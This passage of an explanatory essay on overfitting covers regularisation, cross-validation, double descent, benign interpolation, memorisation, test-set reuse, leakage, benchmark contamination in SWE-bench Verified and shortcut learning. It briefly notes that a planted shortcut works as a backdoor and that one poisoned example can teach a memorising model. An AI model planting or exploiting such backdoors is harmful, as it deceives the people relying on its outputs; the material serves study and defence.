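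Sterkenburg uses this theorem to justify preferring simple models without assuming that the world is simple. Anyone who wants a guarantee that training error is informative has to limit the capacity of the class. The guarantee doesn't determine how much to limit it, because it doesn't cover approximation error. Structural risk minimisation automates part of this choice. The designer orders the classes, for example by the degree of the curve, and the algorithm minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the class and shrinks as data accumulate.

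These bounds are usually uninformative for large neural networks. Zhao shows that for one simple type of network the VC dimension is at most of the order of $p\ln p$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, so the bound becomes informative only when the number of examples is at least comparable to $p$. Many working networks have far more parameters than training examples. Counting labellings therefore can't rule out overfitting in these networks, but that isn't evidence that they overfit.

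### What the standard remedies do

The penalty on squared coefficients from the braking example is called a ridge penalty. With one feature, a true coefficient $\beta$, and $S$ for the sum of the squared feature values in the training set, it again shrinks the least-squares estimate by the factor $S/(S+\lambda)$. With noisy labels, the mean squared error of the coefficient is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda^2\beta^2}{(S+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2 S}{(S+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

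The sum is smallest at $\lambda = \sigma^2/\beta^2$. The braking example had no noise, so its best penalty was zero. With noise, a small enough positive penalty always helps, because as the penalty increases from zero, the variance at first falls faster than the squared bias rises.

With many features, the penalty most strongly shrinks the combinations that vary least in the training set, and these are the combinations that ruined the 90-feature model. Suppose the true rule's outputs have variance 4. Always predicting the average then gives a test error of 5, while least squares with 90 features gives 11. A penalty weight of 22.5 lowers the expected test error to about 2.4, according to the standard large-sample approximation. Rosset and Tibshirani found that a heavy penalty can even make the variance smaller at new inputs than at the training inputs, which reverses the usual order.

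Ridge fails when the signal lies in a combination of features that barely varies in the training set, because the penalty shrinks the signal there along with the noise. The penalty's effect also depends on the features' units. Recording a floor area in square feet instead of square metres makes its coefficient about eleven times smaller, so the penalty barely shrinks it. Practitioners usually rescale features first for this reason. The best penalty weight depends on $\sigma^2$ and $\beta$, which are unknown in practice.

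Early stopping, which had nearly the same effect as a penalty in the braking example, also holds back the poorly measured combinations most. In least squares, gradient descent from zero with step size $\eta$ recovers a fraction $1-(1-\eta S)^t$ of a combination's coefficient after $t$ steps. With $\eta = 0.005$, ten steps recover 99.9% of it where $S = 100$ and only 5% where $S = 1$. Stopping there keeps the well-measured combinations and leaves out most of the noise in the others, which lowers variance but adds some bias. Developers usually decide when to stop by watching the error on examples set aside from training. If there are few of these examples, the choice of stopping point is noisy. Early stopping also loses real patterns that the model learns late. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cautions that for neural networks the correspondence between early stopping and a penalty is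 "heuristic rather than literal".

Cross-validation estimates the test error, so that the designer can choose a penalty, a stopping time or a set of features. It doesn't change a given model's bias or variance. In the five-fold version, the designer splits the training set into five parts, trains on four, measures the error on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been held out once, and averages the results. Each of these models has less training data than the final one, so the estimate is too high on average. For the 50-feature model, training on 80 examples gives an expected error of 2.72, compared with 2.02 for training on all 100. Leaving out one example at a time brings the expected estimate down to 2.04, but it requires training 100 models, and Rosset and Tibshirani note that the estimate, though nearly unbiased, has somewhat high variance.

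Cross-validation fails when the parts of the data aren't independent. If the same house appears in two parts, a model that memorised its price in training appears to predict it in testing. Trying many settings also makes the best score too favourable, because that score is partly due to luck. Repeated use of a test set has the same effect.

Averaging reduces variance directly. If $M$ models each have variance $v$, and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

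$$\rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)\,v}{M}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten models cuts the variance to 37% of that of a single model, and adding more models can't cut it below 30%. Bagging is a common way to get different models from one training set. It trains each model on a random resample of the examples, and it works best for unstable models such as deep decision trees. The average has the same bias as its members, so averaging models that all underfit doesn't help.

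In classification, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single model on hard cases. If only 40% of models recognise a spam email, a majority vote of 101 models has only about a 2% chance of recognising it, compared with 40% for a single model, under the generous assumption that the models err independently. The same vote is almost certain to be right about an email that 90% of models recognise, so voting usually improves overall accuracy while making the errors on hard cases more consistent.

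Adding data is the most reliable way to reduce variance. With 50 features, the expected test error falls from 2.02 at 100 examples to 1.34 at 200 and 1.05 at 1,000. New examples help less when they nearly duplicate old ones, and they can't remove bias caused by the model class or the labels.

Biased labels are common now that many developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" instead of on real outcomes. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate the effect for least squares. Suppose the teacher's labels contain no random noise but have a systematic error with a mean square of 0.1. A student with 50 features and 100 such labels has an expected test error of 1.10, compared with 2.02 if it trains on real outcomes. But its error stays at 1.10 however many teacher labels it receives, and above 551 examples real outcomes give the better model. Measuring how well the student agrees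 with the teacher doesn't reveal the problem. They tested this on 231,521 credit card complaints to a US regulator, using models to decide whether a complaint would end in monetary relief. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while a student trained on real outcomes had a cost 8% lower.

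## Why models that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well

In the least-squares example, the test error rose sharply as the number of features approached the number of examples. When the two numbers are equal, the model starts to fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. Large neural networks often interpolate and still predict well, although textbooks long treated interpolation as a sure sign of overfitting.

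### Networks can learn random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. One network, a small version of the Inception design with about 1.65 million parameters, fitted the true labels perfectly and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. With the same training settings, it also fitted the random labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

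This is a problem for the bounds in the previous section, which depend on the model class and the number of examples. These were the same in the two runs, so a bound that holds for both runs must allow a gap of 90 percentage points. It therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the experiment with random labels rules out the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the model class. If the reachable models formed a simple class, training error would stay close to test error, and a network trained on random labels would have a high training error. The network in the experiment had a training error of zero.

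The number of parameters doesn't explain the result either. A plain network with three layers of 512 units had slightly more parameters than Inception and also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it classified only 52% of the test images correctly. Many functions fit the same training set, and the two networks learned very different ones.

Regularisation was not the main reason these networks predicted well. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so the network achieved most of its accuracy without them. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories without regularisation, and still fitted about 90% with it. The exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues penalised its weights.

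### The second descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues examined what happens as a model grows past the point where it can first fit every training example. They fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with a weighted sum of random wave-shaped features, training only the weights. As they added features, the test error first fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. With 10,000 features, the model could just fit every example, but its classifications of new digits were worthless. With still more features, the test error fell again, below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent and called the point where the error peaks the interpolation threshold.

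Their explanation depends on which interpolating model the algorithm picks. At the threshold, only one model fits the training data exactly, and it needs huge coefficients to pass through every noisy point. A larger class contains many such models, and their algorithm picked the one with the smallest coefficients. They illustrated this by drawing curves through the same ten points. With 40 random features, the curve was jagged, and a scaled measure of the size of its coefficients was about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve looked smoother, and the measure fell to 159.

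Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in random forests and small neural networks. For a network with several outputs, the threshold comes when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples times the number of outputs. A network trained on ImageNet would therefore need about a billion parameters to reach it, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time. Belkin and colleagues concluded that the classical curve described those networks better.

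In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern networks. They also found it when they kept a network's size fixed and trained it for longer. To cover both cases, they defined effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Larger models and longer training both raise this complexity. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes their hypothesis that raising it lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may increase test error when the two are about equal.

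The peak is easy to avoid, and many developers never see it. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, reports that it appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation. Label noise makes the peak more prominent, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't show up when researchers measure how language models improve with size.

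The phenomenon was also observed before it was named. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked it because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularisation, which flattens the peak.

### Least squares with more features than examples

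The example with 100 training examples shows where the second descent comes from. Once the number of features $d$ exceeds the number of examples $n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This happens because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients are always a combination of those inputs.

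Let $r^2$ be the sum of the squared true coefficients, which for independent features of variance 1 is also the variance of the signal. The noise again has variance 1. The expected test error in excess of the noise is

$$\underbrace{r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)}_{\text{lost signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{n}{d-n-1}}_{\text{fitted noise}}.$$

The first term is the squared bias. The $n$ training inputs span only $n$ of the $d$ directions, and the model sets its coefficients to zero in the others, so on average it misses a fraction $1-n/d$ of the signal. The second term is the variance, which has the same form as the earlier expression $d/(n-d-1)$ with $n$ and $d$ exchanged. It shrinks as $d$ grows because the model can fit each label's noise with smaller coefficients spread over more features.

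The table gives the excess error for $r^2=1$. The last column shows what the best ridge penalty would achieve, using the standard large-sample approximation.

| Features $d$ | Excess error without a penalty | With the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 11.20 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The error falls a second time, but only to 1.01, about nine times the error with 10 features. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.00, so the model with 1,000 features has learned nothing useful. With a stronger signal, $r^2=4$, the error reaches a second minimum of about 3.0 near 200 features and then climbs to 3.7 at 1,000, because the error from lost signal grows faster than the error from noise shrinks. The best ridge penalty removes the peak, and the error then simply rises with the number of features.

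Each row of the table is a different problem, since the true rule uses all $d$ features. That makes larger models look worse than they did for Belkin and colleagues, who used the same digit data as they added features. But even when the problem is fixed, the second descent needn't bring the error below its earlier minimum. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, fitted polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine wave. Degree 5 did best in the classical range, degree 20 oscillated wildly, and degree 50 improved on degree 20. They conclude that one can skip the search for the right degree, "over-parametrise and get a good model for free". The comparison they describe doesn't support that, because it is with degree 20, and a developer who searched would choose degree 5.

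The formula also shows how more data can make predictions worse. With 110 features, the excess error rises from 1.07 for 25 examples to 11.20 for 100, because the extra examples bring the model closer to its threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect, and an updated version of *Deep double descent* reports that even quadrupling the training set can make a neural network perform worse. In the linear example, a well-chosen penalty prevents extra data from making predictions worse.

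### What makes interpolation harmless

Minimum-norm interpolation did badly in the table because all the features were equally strong and all carried signal. It does much better when a few strong features carry the signal and very many weak ones carry none. Suppose 10 features with variance 1 determine the true rule, and another 10,000 features, with variance 0.0001 each, are irrelevant. As before, there are 100 examples and the noise has variance 1.

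A model with only the 10 strong features leaves about 90 units of total squared training error. The minimum-norm model uses the weak features to remove this error, so it fits all 100 noisy labels exactly. Each training input has its own random pattern of 10,000 weak values, so small changes to many coefficients can correct the prediction for that input and hardly affect the others. A new input has a different pattern, which barely overlaps with the training patterns. Fitting the noise therefore adds only about $90/10{,}000 = 0.009$ to the squared error on new inputs, and the total excess error is about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for the 10-feature model.

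The weak features also act as a built-in ridge penalty on the strong ones. Fitting noise through a strong feature takes a smaller coefficient, but that coefficient affects the predictions for all 100 examples. The minimum-norm solution therefore uses both kinds of feature, and its coefficients on the strong features match those from a ridge penalty with a weight of about $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$, which barely shrinks them.

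Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when this happens in linear regression. Their result requires a split of the directions in the data into $k$ strong ones and a remainder. If the directions in the remainder have variances $\lambda_i$, their effective number is

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

and the noise adds an error of the order of $k/n + n/R$. In the example this is $10/100 + 100/10{,}000 = 0.11$. So interpolation is harmless if the strong directions are few compared with the examples and the weak ones are many. With only 200 weak features, the noise they absorb would add about 0.8 to the error. The signal must also lie in the strong directions, because the model can't recover signal from the weak ones. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a later analysis by Bartlett's group describes such a model as the sum of a simple part that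 predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show how the choice of features can create this structure. They fitted smooth and less smooth functions with Legendre polynomials, a standard family in which high-degree polynomials are smaller on average and so need larger coefficients. The minimum-norm rule therefore fits as much of the function as possible with low degrees and uses high degrees sparingly. Below the threshold, accuracy depended heavily on the highest degree allowed. Above it, almost any sufficiently high degree worked, but the scaling of the polynomials now mattered. The designer had to choose which features to favour instead of how many to use, but accuracy was less sensitive to that choice.

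Interpolation has three possible outcomes as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the error of the interpolating model approaches the lowest possible error, tempered if it settles at some higher level, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, ends up no better than guessing. Minimum-norm regression can produce all three:

- With 10 strong features and a number of weak ones that grows faster than the number of examples, the noise cost goes to zero, so the overfitting is benign.
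- With twice as many equally strong features as examples, the excess error settles near $r^2/2 + 1$, which is tempered.
- With always ten more equally strong features than examples, the noise cost is $n/9$, which is catastrophic.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, is a tempered classifier. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and the classes are otherwise clearly separated, its error on equally noisy new labels approaches 9.5%, while the lowest possible error is 5%. Half of the rule's errors come from copying wrong labels.

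The CIFAR-10 networks also look more tempered than benign. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the training labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily. The networks still learned much of the signal, but fitting the wrong labels made their predictions worse. Strictly, the three terms describe what happens as the training set grows, so an experiment with one size of training set can't establish which term applies.

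### Why rare cases make memorisation useful

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that fitting every training example can be necessary for the highest accuracy. His argument concerns data with a long tail, meaning many rare types of case that together make up a sizeable share of the total.

Suppose a spam filter has to learn separately for each sender whether their messages are wanted, because other senders give no clue. Of 10,000 training emails, 1,000 come from senders who appear only once, and 400 other senders appear exactly twice. A classical formula due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the share of future email that will come from the senders seen once. It divides twice the number of senders seen twice by the number of training emails, which gives $800/10{,}000$, or 8%. If the filter ignores single examples and guesses, it gets half of these emails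 wrong and loses 4 percentage points of accuracy.

To avoid that loss, the filter has to memorise, meaning that it predicts an email correctly only because that email was in the training set. It can't memorise only the useful examples, because nothing in the training set shows which of the 1,000 senders will never write again or which labels are wrong. Memorising a sender who never writes again does no harm. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the best policy is still to fit all of them, because the filter then makes errors on 5% of future emails from these senders instead of 50%, which is 0.4% of all email instead of 4%.

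How much this matters depends on the length of the tail. If hardly any senders appeared twice, the estimate would imply that most senders seen once are unlikely to return, so memorising them would gain little. The argument also doesn't justify fitting a wrong label within a large group, so the filter should still follow the majority label for the supplier's 500 invoices. An interpolating model also fits the mislabelled invoices, and whether that does harm depends on the kind of structure Bartlett and colleagues described.

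Feldman's argument helps explain why differentially private training did so badly on the rare handwritten 8s, since limiting each example's influence also limits memorisation. It also means that a model good at rare cases will learn from a single poisoned example of a rare type.

### Does any of this overturn the classical theory?

None of these results contradicts a theorem. The bias-variance identity holds on both sides of the threshold, and the least-squares formula above is an instance of it. The classical bounds give a guarantee only when capacity is limited, but as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, lacking that guarantee doesn't imply that a model will predict badly. The rule of thumb that zero training error means poor predictions did fail, as did the hope that these bounds would explain why large networks work.

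Bounds on the generalisation gap can't explain why interpolating models predict well when labels are noisy. If even the best possible classifier errs on 5% of new cases, an interpolating model has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 5%, so its gap is at least 5 points however large the training set. A bound that shrinks to zero as data accumulate therefore can't hold for such a model.

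The first dispute is about how to measure complexity. Belkin and colleagues plotted error against the number of parameters. Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that, for linear regression, trees and boosting, the second descent disappears and the curve takes the ordinary U shape if error is plotted against the effective number of parameters instead. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this critique didn't cover deep learning. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended it to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found that bigger networks don't necessarily learn more complex functions when complexity is measured on new inputs.

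The least-squares example illustrates the objection. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and one measure of its effective parameters is $n$ times the average sum of the squared weights. At each training input, an interpolating model puts a weight of 1 on that example's own label and 0 on the rest, so it has 100 effective parameters. At new inputs the measure is $n^2/(d-n-1)$, which is about 1,111 with 110 features and only 11.1 with 1,000. A 10-feature least-squares model has 11.2 effective parameters at new inputs, so by this measure the 1,000-feature model is about as simple. Its error is nine times as high because it underfits at new inputs, missing 90% of the signal, even though it fits its training set perfectly.

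This seems a good reason to stop using parameter counts to measure complexity. The drawback is that a designer can count parameters before training, whereas the effective number depends on the data and the training method. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) presents a similar view, using a measure based on how many directions in parameter space the data determine. It finds that, among models with almost no training loss, this measure tracks test performance well even though it uses only training data.

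The second dispute is about whether existing theory already explains why large networks generalise. Wilson argues that it does. His main tool is a refinement of the finite-class bound from the previous section. Before seeing the data, assign each model $f$ a weight $P(f)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With the 0-or-1 loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(f) \le R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

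If all models in a finite class get equal weight, $\ln(1/P(f))$ equals $\ln|H|$. The weights can instead favour models that compress into small files, with a file of $C$ bits getting a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$. For 50,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$, a network with no training errors that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error of at most about 8%. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories generally needs at least 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. The bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Unlike the VC dimension, this bound differs between the two runs of Zhang and colleagues.

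Such bounds can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites one that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. He also reproduces the random-label results with simpler models. One of them, a degree-150 polynomial with a larger penalty on higher-degree terms, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others.

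Sterkenburg and colleagues accept such bounds but not the conclusion drawn from them. In the classical theory, a theorem guarantees that a simple class of models has a small gap between training and test error, whatever the data are like. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of individual models, which depends on the language used to describe them. Wilson's bound would be just as valid with a different file format, fixed in advance, that gave a bizarre rule a short description and a smooth rule a long one. The bound is tight only if some model that the designer favoured in advance also fits the data. This happens often with smooth or compressible models, and the reason needs explaining.

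They consider several answers. The world may be simple in the relevant sense, though they find that hard to believe as a general claim. People may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Or the explanation may differ from one field to the next. Wilson partly agrees that the data matter, since he cites evidence that real-world data, like neural networks, tend towards low complexity. He and they then disagree mostly about whether the simplicity of real-world data is an explanation or the thing to be explained.

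Whichever explanation is right, the main practical consequence is that developers can't use training error to choose between models that fit their training data perfectly. These models all have zero training error, whether they predict well or no better than chance. Developers have to compare them using compression bounds, where these are tight enough, or examples held back from training.

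## How test scores hide overfitting

A model's score on held-back examples fairly estimates its accuracy if those examples had no influence on the model and resemble the cases it will handle in use. Choosing between models by their test scores gradually breaks the first condition. Data leakage, where training or evaluation relies on information that would not be available in use, can break either condition. Shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the collected data but not where the model is used, break the second condition.

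### Choosing models by their test scores

Choosing the classifier with the best test score can overfit the test set, just as choosing the luckiest of a thousand coin-tossers overfitted the training set in an earlier example. If a developer tests 1,000 classifiers that guess by coin toss on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, about 1.6 percentage points. The highest score is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or about 55%, but the same classifier falls back to 50% on new cases. With 10,000 test cases, the best score would be only about 51.6%.

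The finite-class bound applies here too, and limits the error to roughly $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ for $k$ classifiers fixed in advance and $n$ test cases. The error can be much larger if the developer uses the scores to build the next model. Suppose she keeps the roughly 500 coin-tossers that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each was right on about 51.3% of the test cases, and these small advantages add up, so the vote scores about 71% on the test set, though its accuracy on new cases is still 50%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that such strategies can inflate a score by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

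Researchers had reused the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether this had inflated accuracy scores. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as possible, and retested a wide range of published models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than chance could explain.

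The rankings, however, hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, later models would probably have gained little on the new ones.

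Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They illustrate this with a model in which accuracy depends on the difference between a classifier's skill $s$ and the average difficulty $d$ of the images. In suitable units,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(s-d),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale, both of the CIFAR-10 drops above correspond to a rise in difficulty of about 0.45, although one is four times as large as the other in percentage points. So the smaller drop for the best model needn't mean that it copes better with change.

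Small choices in data collection can change accuracy by this much. Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images, varying only how often annotators had to agree that an image matched its label. Depending on the set, average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points lower to 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. The 11 to 14 point drop comes from the set whose agreement rate was closest to the original's.

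*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that even that match was biased. With only about ten annotators per image, some poor candidates get a high agreement rate by luck. This happens more often among new candidates than among ImageNet images, which had already passed a quality filter. When Engstrom and colleagues measured both sets again with 40 annotators per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

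That suggests reuse did little damage, but doesn't rule out more. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which comparing rankings wouldn't reveal.

The effect may be small partly because the models are so alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Testing a near-copy of an earlier model adds little chance of a lucky score. The ImageNet test set is also large. Mania and colleagues calculate that its 50,000 images are enough to measure over 250,000 typical models, all to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, provided nobody uses the scores to design the models. Similarity between the models raises that number about fourfold.

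Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured the effect of reuse. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size that the developer fixes before training. They compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a validation set, a separate group of labelled examples reserved for such choices. Tuning on the test set raised average scores by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller benchmarks, one of simplified digits and one of paraphrases. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no gain, nearly always because both methods picked the same combination.

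The rankings again barely changed, and Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be allowed to tune on the test set if they disclose it. Their results support this only when everyone does it. When both were tuned on validation data, one of their ResNets beat a VGG network on CIFAR-10 by 93.61% to 93.58%. If only the VGG had been tuned on the test set, it would have won with 93.71%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment also covers only a single random search, whereas many groups reuse a popular benchmark for years and learn from each other's scores.

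The standard remedy, which works well, is to make every choice on a validation set and use the test set once, at the end. On 1,000 fresh cases, the champion coin-tosser would probably score between 47% and 53%. When many teams share a test set, its owners can hide the labels and limit how much teams can learn from the scores. Mania and colleagues cite a method that adds noise to the reported scores and, in the worst case, allows quadratically more evaluations.

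### Leakage

Using a test set only once doesn't help if information has leaked into the evaluation some other way. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage in three groups.

Four types of leakage come from failing to keep the training and test sets apart. Some studies have no test set, and others have the same example in both sets. In other studies, researchers use the whole dataset to select features, or to fill in missing values, before they split it.

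Another type of leakage occurs when a model uses features it could not legitimately have. For example, a spam filter might use a record of whether the recipient moved the message to the junk folder, but that record doesn't exist when the message arrives.

The remaining three types involve a test set that doesn't represent the cases the researchers make claims about. It may contain data from before the training period, so that the model uses later data to predict earlier events. It may include the same people as the training set, although the claim is about new people. Or it may be an unrepresentative selection, such as one that leaves out borderline cases.

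Selecting features before splitting the data can make useless features look predictive. With 100 randomly labeled examples and 1,000 useless yes-or-no features, the best feature will match about 66 of the labels by chance. A researcher who picks that feature using all 100 examples, then splits them into two halves, will find that it also predicts about 66% of the test half correctly. Cross-validation gives the same false result, because the selection has already used every part of the data. If the researcher splits the data first and selects on the training half alone, the expected test accuracy is 50%, which is correct for random labels.

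Such errors are common in published science. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan drew on reviews by researchers in 17 fields and counted 294 affected papers. The latest count, updated in May 2024 in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields. The share of affected papers varies widely. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

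These figures can't give an overall error rate, because the list includes only reviews that found problems and researchers in many fields have never checked. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate. Kapoor and Narayanan add that most reviewers read only the papers and so missed errors that appear only in the code. An affected paper's claim may still hold up under a correct analysis.

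Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined every paper on predicting civil wars in their review that reported complex models doing better than logistic regression, a simple and much older method. All of them had leakage. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with values filled in this way, and one had used features that were proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Leakage had therefore changed the answer to the main scientific question, whereas test-set reuse hardly did so in the image benchmarks.

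Splitting the data before any other step prevents one kind of leakage, the use of test data in selection and preprocessing. Removing duplicates and keeping all of one person's records on the same side of the split deals with the most obvious dependence between the training and test sets. Block cross-validation also keeps larger groups of related examples on the same side. When the claim is about the future, the test data should come from after the training period. No general procedure can determine whether a feature is legitimate, because that takes knowledge of the subject.

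Checklists can prompt researchers to consider these points. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions about leakage, and *reforms* (2023), a broader reporting standard agreed on by 19 researchers, has 32 questions. Researchers can still answer wrongly, though. None of the errors in the civil war papers was visible from the text, and Princeton University notes that others can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

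### Benchmark answers in the training data

Developers train large language models on huge collections of public text that may contain the test questions, so careful splitting can't prevent leakage. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without being able to solve similar new problems.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was especially exposed because each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 public software projects, where the original fix is also public. The model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over up to 15 turns per task. For some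 tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description.

This proves exposure but doesn't show how much it raised the scores. OpenAI found signs that it helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and the software version that had introduced it.

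OpenAI's audit also found faulty tests. Among 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, engineers found serious faults in 59.4% (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. If nobody could pass these tasks without knowledge of the hidden tests, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could easily reflect such knowledge rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

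OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass, so the faults can lower or raise scores.

The most reliable protection is to have experts write new tasks and keep them private, but this is expensive. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive markers that let developers find the files and remove them from their training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them, and neither measure helps once a model has trained on the answers.

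### Shortcuts

Even a private, carefully separated test set can mislead if it has the same quirks as the training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images that followed the same pattern. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

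At least three rules fit those training images. One uses the shape, another the position, and a third the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images shows which rule the designer wants, and all three would score equally well on a test set from the same source.

Photographs contain similar patterns. Suppose half of a collection shows cows, 95% of the cows stand on grass, and 95% of the other photographs contain no grass. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 95% of the time in both the training set and the test set, so the generalisation gap is zero. On a beach, the rule misses every cow. (An attacker can also plant a shortcut deliberately, which is how a backdoor works.)

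Strictly speaking, this isn't overfitting, because the model has fitted an accident of how people collected the data rather than accidents of one particular sample. Another sample from the same source would also show cows on grass, so cross-validation can't reveal the problem, and more data from that source won't fix it. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

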